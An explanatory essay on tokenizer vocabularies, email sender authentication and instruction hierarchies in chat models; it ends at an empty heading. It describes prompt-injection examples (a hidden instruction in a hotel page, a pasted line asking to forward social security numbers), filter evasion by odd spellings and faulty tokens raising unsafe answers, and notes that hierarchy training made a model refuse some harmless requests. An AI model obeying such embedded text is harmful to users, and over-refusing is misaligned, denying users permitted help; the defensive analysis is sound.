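Developers fix a language model's vocabulary before they train the model, much as the designers of IPv4 fixed the length of an address before most of the internet existed. The model then reads and writes all text as sequences of entries from that vocabulary. A few entries are the special tokens that chat templates use as role markers. Nearly all the others are ordinary pieces of text, which an algorithm picks by counting.

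### Byte-pair encoding on three words

The usual algorithm for building a tokenizer's vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation software, which typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and handled other words poorly. With a vocabulary of word pieces, the software could form words that weren't in its training data.

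The algorithm starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. For a text made up of "low", "lower" and "lowest", the merges go like this:

| | low | lower | lowest | Most frequent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | l o w | l o w e r | l o w e s t | l + o (3 times) |
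| After merge 1 | lo w | lo w e r | lo w e s t | lo + w (3 times) |
| After merge 2 | low | low e r | low e s t | low + e (2 times) |
| After merge 3 | low | lowe r | lowe s t | No pair occurs twice |

At the start, "o + w" is as common as "l + o", and the algorithm takes the pair it counted first. Three merges shorten the text from 14 tokens to 6 and expand the vocabulary from 7 entries to 10. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so "slower" becomes "s", "lowe" and "r". "Lowe" got a token because it occurred twice, even though it isn't a meaningful part of these words.

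The tokenizer for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, starts from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters, so it can encode any text in any script. Its vocabulary has 50,257 entries. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers, lists 262,145 for Google's Gemma 3, released in 2025.

### Why a trained model keeps its vocabulary

A model uses a token's number to look up a row in a table, which holds the vector it learned for that token. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a vector of 4,096 numbers for each, so the table contains about 525 million parameters. A second table of the same size, which the model uses to score each possible next token, brings the total to over a billion, about 13 percent of the model.

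If a developer swapped in another vocabulary of the same size, token 5,000 might change from "river" to "tax", but the model would still look up the vector for "river". The rest of its weights were also trained to work with the old vectors. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) describes the tokenizer as a separately trained part that the model cannot revise. People who fine-tune someone else's model also inherit its tokenizer, as Câmara (2026) points out in *Inherited Weights*.

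### Tokens the model has hardly seen

After the second merge in the example, every "lo" has become part of "low", but "lo" stays in the vocabulary. A model trained only on that text would never encounter the "lo" token, so it would not learn a useful vector for it. If a user typed "lot", which splits into "lo" and "t", the model might respond erratically.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched a range of open-weight models for such under-trained tokens. They used each model's learned vectors to pick out the most suspicious 2 percent of its vocabulary, then tested those tokens with prompts that would make the model very likely to repeat an ordinary token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it less than a 1 percent chance. Typically 0.1 to 1 percent of a vocabulary failed the test. In Llama 3 8B, 556 tokens did.

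Borrowing another model's vocabulary increases the number of under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo tested about 1,000 candidate tokens each in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. GPT-2 XL had 67 under-trained tokens. GPT-J, which used GPT-2's vocabulary but different training data, had 200, including the username "SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-NeoX had only 10, probably in part because its developers built the vocabulary from the same data they trained the model on. Developers still often borrow vocabularies. Meta and Alibaba both extended OpenAI's GPT-4 vocabulary, and their models inherited some of its faulty tokens.

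OpenAI introduced its next vocabulary with GPT-4o in 2024. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a panel of experts label its Chinese tokens of three or more characters. The panel classed 46.6 percent as polluted, mostly phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. When asked to repeat these phrases, GPT-4.1 succeeded with 51.7 percent, compared with 96.7 percent of normal Chinese tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, which uses the older vocabulary, repeated all the polluted phrases, presumably because its tokenizer split them into more familiar pieces. OpenAI still kept the newer vocabulary through GPT-5, and *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) lists it as the tokenizer for "GPT-4o and later OpenAI models".

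### Spelling and numbers

A model receives "meeting" as a single number, so it has to learn the word's seven letters from other text. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten open models could repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Between 11.9 and 19.5 percent of tokens failed at least one test. This is a much broader definition of a faulty token than Land and Bartolo's, since a model can use a word well and still miscount its letters. But in every model, fewer than a third of the faulty tokens failed only the counting test. The Qwen models ran with reasoning turned off and might have done better with it on.

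Some failures affect more than spelling. One model misidentified "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a game about building forts, but answered correctly when a space split the name into two ordinary tokens.

Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merges that produced the faulty tokens. On Qwen3.8-27B this repaired 41 percent of them but broke 6.5 percent of the good ones, which are far more numerous, so the overall failure rate rose from 11.9 to 12.7 percent. Without the merge for "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure". They then left the tokenizer unchanged and replaced each faulty token, just before it reached the model, with other tokens that spell the same text. This repaired 85 percent of the faulty tokens on average and broke none of the good ones. The method takes little work to add to an existing model, but the operator has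 to rebuild the list of replacements whenever the model's weights change.

Numbers cause a similar problem. GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234 becomes "123" and "4", while 12345 becomes "123" and "45". The tens digit is in the first token of 1234 but the second token of 12345, which makes it harder to line up columns for addition. Stability AI modified this tokenizer to split numbers into single digits, which uses more tokens. Current models can work through a sum in writing or call a calculator, so the grouping probably does little harm to everyday arithmetic.

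### What other languages pay

The algorithm gives the most tokens to whatever is most common in its text, which is usually English. GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", probably from an online shop's software, but its tokenizer needs six tokens for the four-letter Bulgarian word for "why". *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) gives these examples and compares translations of the same 2,000 sentences in 200 languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Portuguese came closest to English but needed about 50 percent more tokens, and Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 15 times as many as English.

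Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, repeated the comparison with newer tokenizers. These are the numbers of tokens per English token for three of OpenAI's vocabularies:

| | GPT-2 (about 50,000 entries) | GPT-4 (about 100,000) | GPT-4o (about 200,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.26 |
| Vietnamese | 4.60 | 2.47 | 1.50 |
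| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 1.59 |
| Bengali | 9.70 | 5.89 | 1.72 |
| Armenian | 10.04 | 10.02 | 1.80 |
| Shan | 19.09 | 15.33 | 8.10 |

Most providers charge by the token, so a Shan speaker using GPT-4o pays about eight times as much as an English speaker for the same content, and the model takes longer to process it. GPT-4o can handle 128,000 tokens at a time, but in Shan they hold only as much content as about 15,800 tokens of English. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) tested an OpenAI model in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more for poorer results.

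The gap has narrowed a great deal for Hindi and Bengali, but it hasn't closed. Using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Câmara found that Amharic still needs 6.8 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer. IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on a study of 200 languages, says token counts within one model can differ by up to 17 times between languages. Even well-resourced European languages cost more. For *The Nordic token tax*, Silfverström (2026) sent 3,000 sentences to twelve recent models and was billed for 32 to 68 percent more tokens in Swedish than in English, depending on the model.

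How well a tokenizer handles a language depends less on the number of speakers than one might expect. Churchill and Skiena found that Danish and Norwegian do well because they use the Latin alphabet, while Hindi and Urdu, with far more speakers, do worse. Developers can add tokens for neglected languages, but each one enlarges the model's tables or replaces another token.

Câmara, who founded a company that develops language models, reports that a vocabulary built for Portuguese needed fewer tokens, relative to its own count for English, than six widely used ones did for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the global South. The comparison is less favourable than it sounds because, as *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* warns, this kind of ratio makes a tokenizer that handles English badly look better than it is.

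### When a filter and a model split text differently

Many services screen messages with a filter, often a smaller model with its own tokenizer. An unusual spelling may split a word into tokens the filter doesn't recognize, while the main model still recognizes the word. The filter then lets through a message it would normally stop. Sharing a tokenizer would remove one source of disagreement between the models, but they would still have learned different things about each token.

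Faulty tokens may also weaken the main model's safeguards. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent. Replacing the tokens with equivalent ones cut that share to 6.1 percent.

### Who has changed vocabulary since 2024

Lock-in could apply to a particular vocabulary, to the general method of splitting text into word pieces, or to the token as a unit for prices and limits. Individual vocabularies have been fairly easy to replace when a developer trains a new model. In 2024 OpenAI doubled its vocabulary to about 200,000 entries with GPT-4o, and Meta went from 32,000 in Llama 2 to 128,256 in Llama 3. Alibaba's Qwen models grew from about 152,000 entries in 2025 to about 248,000 in 2026. None of these companies needed anyone else's agreement, and customers could keep sending ordinary text.

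Customers may still notice a change of tokenizer on their bills. Anthropic introduced a new one with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, saying that it improved how the model processed text but could turn the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens, so a prompt that used to be 10,000 tokens and cost 5 cents could cost up to 6.75 cents. A fixed token limit could also hold about a quarter less text.

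Outside measurements are near the top of that range or above it. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* found increases of 32 to 45 percent in traffic through a service that routes requests to many models, though it compared ratios between two tokenizers rather than identical texts. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* counted 31 percent more tokens for a code file. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 still used tokens more efficiently overall on an internal coding test, and advised customers to measure the effect on their own work. According to Chill 77's *【Day 11】新世代 tokenizer* (2026), the later Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also use the new generation of tokenizers.

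### Moving a trained model to another tokenizer

Changing the vocabulary is harder for people who already have a trained model and can't afford to train another from the beginning. They can keep the old vocabulary and extend it. Rakuten expanded a vocabulary of 32,000 entries to 48,000 for Japanese, then continued training so that the model could learn vectors for the new entries. Land and Bartolo found that a few of the added tokens remained under-trained. *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs* (2024) studies how to do this with only 0.01 GB of text in the new language.

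A new token needs a starting vector, and a simple choice is the average of the vectors for the pieces it replaces. Silfverström notes that GPT-6.1 splits the Swedish word "mötet" (the meeting) into "mö" and "tet", so a new token for the whole word could start with the average of their vectors. Churchill and Skiena tried to avoid further training. They ran the old pieces through part of a small Llama model, averaged the outputs, and calculated a single input vector that would produce nearly that average. They did this for characters in 12 languages that had each needed several tokens. The model's final internal state was often similar before and after the change, but that doesn't guarantee equally good answers.

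Replacing the whole vocabulary takes more work. One way is distillation, in which developers train a new model to imitate an old one, and the new model can use a different tokenizer or none. *SOMBRERO* (2026) describes how Bolmo used this method to turn a trained model into one that reads bytes while keeping much of what the original had learned.

### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary. It works with the 256 possible bytes, so it receives every letter and has no leftover fragments. But English text averages roughly four bytes per token, so a byte-level model has about four times as many positions to process as a model that uses tokens. The standard design compares each position with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons rises about 16-fold.

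Hierarchical models reduce the computation by grouping bytes into patches. A small network handles the bytes, and a large one works on the shorter sequence of patches. The Byte Latent Transformer starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict, while H-Net learns where to place boundaries during training. The patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so a rare word doesn't need its own row in an embedding table.

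Results on small models are promising. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), a 680-million-parameter byte-level model beat a 1.5-billion-parameter token-based model of the Llama 3.2 type and was less affected by typos and odd capitalization. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) tested several ways of grouping bytes in English text and found that models with no grouping beat all the grouped ones. But the grouped models were faster and used less memory, so it isn't clear which a developer should prefer.

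Generating text is still a bottleneck. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) notes that most hierarchical models write one byte at a time, and it proposes predicting several at once. It also describes word-piece tokenization as still dominant. That dominance is only partly evidence of lock-in, because if byte-level models are slower to run, developers have a good reason to keep tokens even if switching were easy. The case for lock-in would be much stronger if byte-level models became as fast and accurate as token-based ones at full scale and developers still avoided them.

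Using bytes instead of tokens would not treat languages equally either. Petrov and colleagues found that Shan takes 3.94 times as many bytes as English. The cause is UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, which uses one byte for an English letter and three for each Shan consonant or vowel sign. A byte-level model would depend on this encoding, which nearly all software shares, instead of on a vocabulary that one company can change.

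### The token as a unit of price

Charging by the token makes sense for providers because each token a model reads or writes takes computing time. Customers have since built budgets and usage limits around tokens. Tokens even appear in national statistics. Hale (2026) reports in *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* that China uses 140 trillion tokens a day.

Prices per token are hard to compare across developers because each developer decides how much text a token covers. Playcode's file came to 681 tokens with the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-5 models and 1,178 with Claude's newest tokenizer. At the same price per token, the file would cost 73 percent more to send to Claude. The comparison doesn't measure which model would do a better job or how many tokens each would use in its answer.

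Customers can also find the count hard to check. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* left out Claude and Gemini because neither has a public tokenizer. Anthropic offers a counting service, but customers who use it are still relying on the seller's count. Willison (2026) used that service to build a tool that compares token counts across Claude models, described in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*.

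The token as a billing unit looks harder to displace than any particular vocabulary. A provider can change its tokenizer without changing its price list, as Anthropic did, so a new vocabulary gives it little reason to change how it bills. Even a byte-level model could be sold by the token if its provider defined a token as four bytes. Providers set the unit, and customers pay more when their text takes more tokens, especially those who write in languages with high token counts.

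Charging by the character would be easier to check, but Petrov and colleagues found that speakers of some languages would still pay at least 2.5 times as much as English speakers. Câmara suggests charging for a completed task instead, so that the price wouldn't depend on the tokenizer. Buyer and seller would then have to agree on when a task was complete, a judgement they don't have to make when billing by the token.

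## Email: a sender's name that nobody checks

Like the source address in an IPv4 packet, the sender's name in an email is whatever the sending machine writes there. Mail servers pass messages to one another using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), whose 1982 specification included no way to check who sent a message. Engineers have since added three optional checks. Only the third covers the sender's name as the reader sees it, and it did not join the internet's standards track until May 2026.

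### Two senders in one message

When Alice at a.com writes to Bob at b.com, her mail server connects to Bob's and sends it a series of short text commands. Bob's server answers most of them with a code, such as 250 for "OK". This exchange is based on one that Chen, Paxson and Jiang, in *Composition Kills*, use to explain the protocol:

| Alice's server sends | Purpose | Does Bob see it? |
|---|---|---|
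| HELO a.com | Names the sending server | No |
| MAIL FROM: sender@a.com | Gives an address for reports of failed delivery | Usually not |
| RCPT TO: receiver@b.com | Names the mailbox to deliver to | Usually not |
| DATA | Announces the message itself | No |
| From: Alice, alice@a.com | Names the author | Yes |
| To: Bob, bob@b.com | Names the addressee | Yes |
| Subject: Hello from Alice | Gives the subject | Yes |
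| Hi Bob, I'm Alice. | The text | Yes |
| A dot on a line by itself | Ends the message | No |

Engineers call the MAIL FROM and RCPT TO addresses the envelope. Servers use the envelope to deliver the message, while Bob's mail program shows him the From and To lines in the message itself. This separation lets a mailing company send a shop's mail and collect the failed deliveries at the mailing company's own address. It also makes blind copies possible, because the envelope can include a recipient whom the To line leaves out.

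But nothing in SMTP requires the two sender addresses to match, and the basic protocol verifies neither. If someone writes a bank's address in the From line, Bob's program will display it. If the MAIL FROM address is false, any report of failed delivery goes to someone who didn't send the message.

The dot that ends the message is another in-band marker, but SMTP protects it, unlike the sender's name at the top. The sending server adds an extra dot to any line of text that begins with one, and the receiving server removes it, so a dot in the text can't end the message early.

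### A network of acquaintances

Jonathan Postel wrote the 1982 specification, RFC 821, for a network made up mostly of military sites, universities and company laboratories. Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP* argues that putting reliability ahead of security made sense at the time, because connections were slow and often failed, and the network had so few machines that everyone involved could recognise everyone else.

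A check would also have been hard to build. All three later checks rely on DNS lookups, which did not exist until 1983. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), an update of SMTP, still describes a protocol designed to transport and deliver mail.

The weakness was always openly known. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the new standard for the third check, describes the From address as part of a body of data "trivially forged throughout the history of email".

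### What SPF and DKIM check

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks whether a server may send mail for a domain. The owner of a.com publishes a list of permitted IP addresses in DNS. Bob's server looks up the list for the domain in MAIL FROM and checks whether the connecting machine's address is on it. Forging the source address of the packets would not normally help an attacker, because SMTP needs replies, which would go to the forged address.

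DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), published in 2007, adds a digital signature to an email. Alice's server uses a secret key to calculate the signature from the text and certain header lines, and names a.com as the signer. Bob's server fetches the matching public key from a.com's DNS records. If the signature is valid, someone with a.com's secret key signed the message, and nobody has altered the signed parts since.

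Neither SPF nor DKIM checks the domain in the From line. A criminal with their own domain can list their own server for SPF, sign the message with their own DKIM key and still put the bank's address in the From line. Both checks pass because they correctly confirm the criminal's domain, which Bob probably never sees.

Receivers were also unsure what an SPF or DKIM failure meant. Many legitimate domains had set up neither, so a missing signature was not evidence of forgery.

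### What DMARC adds

A message passes DMARC if the domain in its From line matches at least one domain that SPF or DKIM has confirmed. By default the match is loose, so news.example.com matches foo.example.com because both belong to example.com. A domain's owner can require an exact match, but Herr and Levine report that nearly all owners have found the loose version sufficient.

The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail. There are three options:

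- **none** expresses no preference about what the receiver should do
- **quarantine** marks the message as suspicious
- **reject** treats the failure as a clear sign that the use of the domain is not valid

Owners can also ask receivers for regular reports on mail that uses their domain. The reports help owners find forgeries and genuine mail they have forgotten to set up properly.

DMARC was widely used before May 2026, under an earlier informational specification that was not an IETF standard. Herr and Levine's version, RFC 9989, is a proposed standard.

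A DMARC pass confirms only that the domain's owner authorised its use. The part of the address before the @ sign isn't verified, so a pass can't show which person at a.com wrote the message. DMARC also doesn't detect look-alike domains, such as one that replaces a letter with a similar digit, or check the display name, which is the free text beside the address. Someone can use a bank's name as the display name, send the message from a domain they own, and pass the check. Herr and Levine call this kind of attack increasingly common.

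A system called S/MIME can sign mail for individual people, but it has spread mainly in particular sectors, such as government. Herr and Levine attribute its limited use elsewhere to the difficulty of managing keys.

The three checks can also fail when programs interpret the same message differently, as happened with the zero byte in website certificates. Chen and colleagues found 18 ways to use such differences to get a forged message through, and reported them to the affected companies.

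### Forwarding and mailing lists

SPF and DKIM work best when a message goes directly from the author's server to the reader's. Many messages pass through another server on the way, with different results:

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank writes directly to a customer | Passes for the bank | Passes for the bank | Passes |
| A criminal puts the bank in the From line | Passes for the criminal's domain | Passes for the criminal's domain | Fails |
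| The bank's message reaches the customer through a forwarding address | Usually fails | Passes for the bank | Passes |
| A mailing list adds a footer to a member's message | Passes for the list's domain | Fails for the member's domain | Fails |

Suppose a customer has given the bank an old university address that forwards everything to a mailbox elsewhere. The mailbox provider receives the bank's message from the university's server, which isn't on the bank's list, so SPF fails. The university hasn't changed the message, so the bank's DKIM signature is still valid and DMARC passes. The standard therefore forbids domains with a reject policy from relying on SPF alone. The IETF group that wrote it also discussed removing SPF from DMARC, but could not agree.

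Mailing lists cause more trouble because they often change the message. Suppose Alice's employer has a reject policy and she writes to a gardening list with 500 members. The list adds "[gardening]" to the subject and a footer to the text, which breaks her employer's signature. SPF passes, but only for the list's domain, which doesn't match the From line. Providers that follow her employer's policy then refuse the message. The list's software treats the refusals as signs of dead addresses, so it may unsubscribe the recipients.

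The standard has rules for senders and receivers to avoid this. Domains whose users might write to mailing lists should not publish a "reject" policy. Any that still want to should first publish "none" for at least a month, then "quarantine" for as long, and compare the results. Receivers must not refuse a message only because the sender's policy is "reject". If they have no other evidence, they should treat the message as suspicious. Herr and Levine admit that few organisations do any of this and that their advice is unlikely to change that.

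Over the past decade, all mailing-list software has adopted some way of changing the From line so that messages pass DMARC. Some lists substitute their own address, and others turn bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. Either way, the From line shows an address the author doesn't use, even though DMARC was supposed to make that line trustworthy.

### DKIM2

The IETF first tried to fix forwarding with the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), in which each forwarder records whether a message passed the checks on arrival and signs that record. But the receiver has to trust the forwarder, and *DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025) says a forwarder could rewrite most of a message and still claim it was the original. ARC never came into wide use, and the draft *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) recommends that mail operators stop relying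 on it between organisations.

DKIM's proposed successor, DKIM2, is not yet a standard. Its latest draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), is dated 1 November 2026. It requires every server that forwards a message to add its own signature, and a server that alters the message must also add instructions for undoing the alteration. In the gardening example, Bob's server would remove "[gardening]" and the footer, recover Alice's original message and check her employer's signature against it. The list would no longer need to disguise her address.

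DKIM2 signatures also cover the envelope. An ordinary DKIM signature doesn't have to show who a message was for, so someone who gets one signed advertisement can send it to millions of people and the signature will still be valid. With DKIM2, a receiver can check whether it was an intended recipient. Reports of failed delivery also go back along the chain of servers that handled the message, so they can't reach a stranger whose address someone forged.

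These benefits depend on forwarders adopting DKIM2, and one that doesn't will break the chain. Gondwana and colleagues expect receivers to manage at first by tracking which addresses forward mail to them. The transition should still be easier than the one to IPv6. DKIM2 puts its information in extra header lines that older servers can ignore, so a domain that adopts it can still exchange mail with everyone else. Its designers also work at Fastmail, an email company, and at Google and Yahoo, which at least could give it a very large number of users.

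### Who does the work and who benefits

DMARC adoption began slowly. *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric et al., 2015) studied mail servers for the million most popular domains and more than a year of Gmail's connections. The largest providers, such as Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook, were already authenticating their messages, but only 1.1 percent of the more than 700,000 other servers specified a DMARC policy.

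One reason is that the people who do the work aren't the ones who benefit most. To take part fully, a domain's owner has to list its servers, sign its mail, publish a policy, and collect and study the reports. If a company uses outside services to send newsletters or invoices, each one has to be set up correctly before the company can safely choose the "reject" policy, because a mistake could block genuine mail. Most of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise have received forged messages. Networks have the same weak incentive to filter forged source addresses out of their outgoing traffic.

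A bank has more incentive to authenticate its mail than a small firm that criminals rarely imitate, because the bank's customers may blame it for forgeries or stop trusting its real messages. Receivers can put some pressure on senders, but a receiver that refused all unauthenticated mail would lose genuine messages, and its users would complain.

Mail systems generally let a message through when a protection is missing. This makes gradual adoption possible, but it also gives attackers a way around the protection. Email encryption was optional too, and Durumeric and colleagues found that in seven countries, attackers on the network caused more than 20 percent of the messages arriving at Gmail to be unencrypted. Authentication is also optional in the Model Context Protocol for AI tools.

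Large mailbox providers can change the incentive, because senders need to reach their users. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record from bulk senders, which Google defined as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer mail services in 2025. A company that ignores these rules now risks losing contact with its own customers. Such mandates are one of the main ways to change an entrenched convention.

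However, the rules accept a policy of none, so a domain can comply without asking anyone to block a forgery, and more domains publish a DMARC record than enforce one. But bulk senders also have to make the From line match SPF or DKIM, which is much of the work needed before moving to quarantine or reject.

### Fraud that passes every check

In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a supplier or manager and persuades someone to send money to the wrong account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of this kind in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost more. Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* gives 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion for 2024, so reported losses rose by about 10 percent in a year.

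Not all of this sum can be attributed to SMTP's missing check. The FBI defines the crime by the compromise of email accounts and other means of communication, including phone numbers and virtual meetings. A criminal who has broken into a supplier's real account can send a false invoice from the supplier's own server, and the message will pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC because it does come from that domain. Other criminals use a look-alike domain, which DMARC does not cover.

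Another of the FBI's categories, phishing and spoofing, covers messages and calls from people posing as a legitimate company. In 2025 it had far more complaints (191,561) but much smaller losses ($216 million). That total doesn't measure the losses from forged email addresses either, because the category includes text messages and phone calls. The FBI also files each complaint under only one type of crime, so a forged email that led to a large business payment could appear under business email compromise instead.

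## System prompt hierarchies: authority the model has to learn

An application attaches a role to each message in a chat, and the model must have learned how much authority that role carries. It can't look this up the way an email server can look up whether a machine may send mail for a domain. Developers call the ranking of roles an instruction hierarchy, and it determines whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict.

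### From a system message to a chain of command

OpenAI opened its chat models to outside programmers in March 2023 with three roles: system, user and assistant. Programmers put standing instructions in the system message, though OpenAI's documentation warned that the model did not always give it much weight. In May 2024 OpenAI published its first Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, summarised the order of authority as platform (OpenAI itself), developer (a company that builds an application on OpenAI's models), user, then tool, and thought hardly any other order could work.

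In December 2024 OpenAI gave developers a message role of their own and kept the system role for itself. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has six levels:

| Level | Who or what it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | No instructions for building a bomb |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages | Different rules for younger users |
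| Developer | The company that builds the application | Discuss only recipes |
| User | The person using the application | Summarise this page |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context can override | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |
| No authority | Web pages, files, tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages | A command hidden in a web page |

The February 2025 version of the *Model Spec* had a single platform level. OpenAI later split it into root and system levels because some OpenAI rules should never vary, while others need to vary with the product or the user's age.

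The current version dates from 29 October 2026 and is reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. One rule, on controlling the side effects of an action, moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. The new version also treats manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk and forbids the model from getting round a restriction by delegating the task.

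Anthropic's published constitution for its models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), names three principals, the parties on whose behalf Claude acts: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. OpenAI calls operators "developers". Principals normally get trust in that order, but the order isn't strict. An operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses trust, and users keep some protections that no operator can remove. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast.

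### A hotel page with an instruction in it

Suppose a travel agency tells its booking assistant not to discuss other agencies. A customer asks the assistant to summarize a hotel's web page and to say whether another agency offers the room for less. The page contains a hidden instruction for AI systems to say that every other hotel in town is closed.

Under OpenAI's procedure, the model first collects the instructions that might apply. The agency's rule has developer-level authority, and the customer's two requests have user-level authority. The hidden sentence has no authority because it arrived in a tool result. The model then drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, which removes the price comparison. It would also drop a request that the customer had since replaced with a newer one. It should end up summarising the page, declining to compare agencies and leaving out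 the claim about the other hotels.

Claude should give much the same reply for slightly different reasons. The agency has an obvious business reason not to advertise its rivals, so Claude should follow the rule without asking for a justification. It should treat the hidden sentence as information about the page, perhaps worth mentioning to the customer. It should also tell the customer that it can't help with the comparison, so they can look elsewhere. The agency cannot switch off this protection. OpenAI gives operators broad latitude and trusts that those that restrict users too heavily will be less competitive.

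Someone can delegate authority to a page. If the customer had asked the assistant to follow the hotel's booking instructions, OpenAI would want the model to follow those that were clearly intended and low-risk, such as choosing dates, and to ask before doing something serious, such as sending a copy of a passport. Delegation can also be partial. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells the model to use a customer's quoted preferences for style but not substance. The preferences include instructions to thank the customer for shopping there and to grant any shipping discount they want. The model should thank the customer but not grant the discount.

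Sometimes the model has to guess where a user's own words end. In another example, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for an email summarising it. The last line of the pasted text is a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. Nothing marks that line as part of the article. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, then ask whether the user meant the last line as an instruction. It advises operators to avoid the problem by putting untrusted text in a dedicated block or in a structured format such as JSON. The boundary is still an in-band marker, and an operator who uses JSON has to escape the characters that could end the block early.

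### Training on conflicts

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) introduced the usual training method at OpenAI. It compared the chat models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, the setting that gives the core of an operating system full control of the machine. Operating systems had dealt with this by giving programs different levels of privilege, and the paper proposed that models do the same with instructions.

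"The Instruction Hierarchy: Training LLMs to Prioritize Privileged Instructions" used examples of instructions that agree as well as instructions that conflict, since a model that ignored everything from users would be useless. For agreement, it split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts placed at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflict, it trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. On GPT-3.5, this improved the defence against attempts to extract the system prompt by 63 percent. The model also became over 30 percent more robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules, although the training data contained none. However, it refused some harmless requests.

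The comparison with an operating system fails because a chat model has no component that enforces privilege. When an ordinary program attempts a privileged operation, the processor blocks it. In a chat model, the same weights process the system message and the web page. Training can make the model very likely to follow the right text, but nothing outside the weights stops it from following the wrong one.

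Later training sets have more difficult conflicts or more levels. OpenAI released one called IH-Challenge in March 2026. Its tasks are simple enough for a short program to check whether the model obeyed the higher-priority instruction. During training, a second model searches for messages that make the first one fail. OpenAI reported that training on IH-Challenge raised GPT-5 mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1 to 94.1 percent.

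*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found no published recipe with more than three or four levels and trained a model on five. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and the gravity-weighted version penalises a violation more heavily if it overrides a higher level. Each extra level adds conflicts for the training to cover. Three levels can conflict in 3 pairings, five levels in 10, and ten levels in 45.

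Models may also learn the ranking without a special training set. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that much recent training data consists of logged conversations with role labels, in which the assistant nearly always does what the system prompt asks. A model trained on these logs learns to follow the system prompt, and its own conversations can become training data for later models. This seems likely, but it would take an experiment to measure how much of a model's obedience comes from logs rather than deliberate training.

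### What models go by instead of roles

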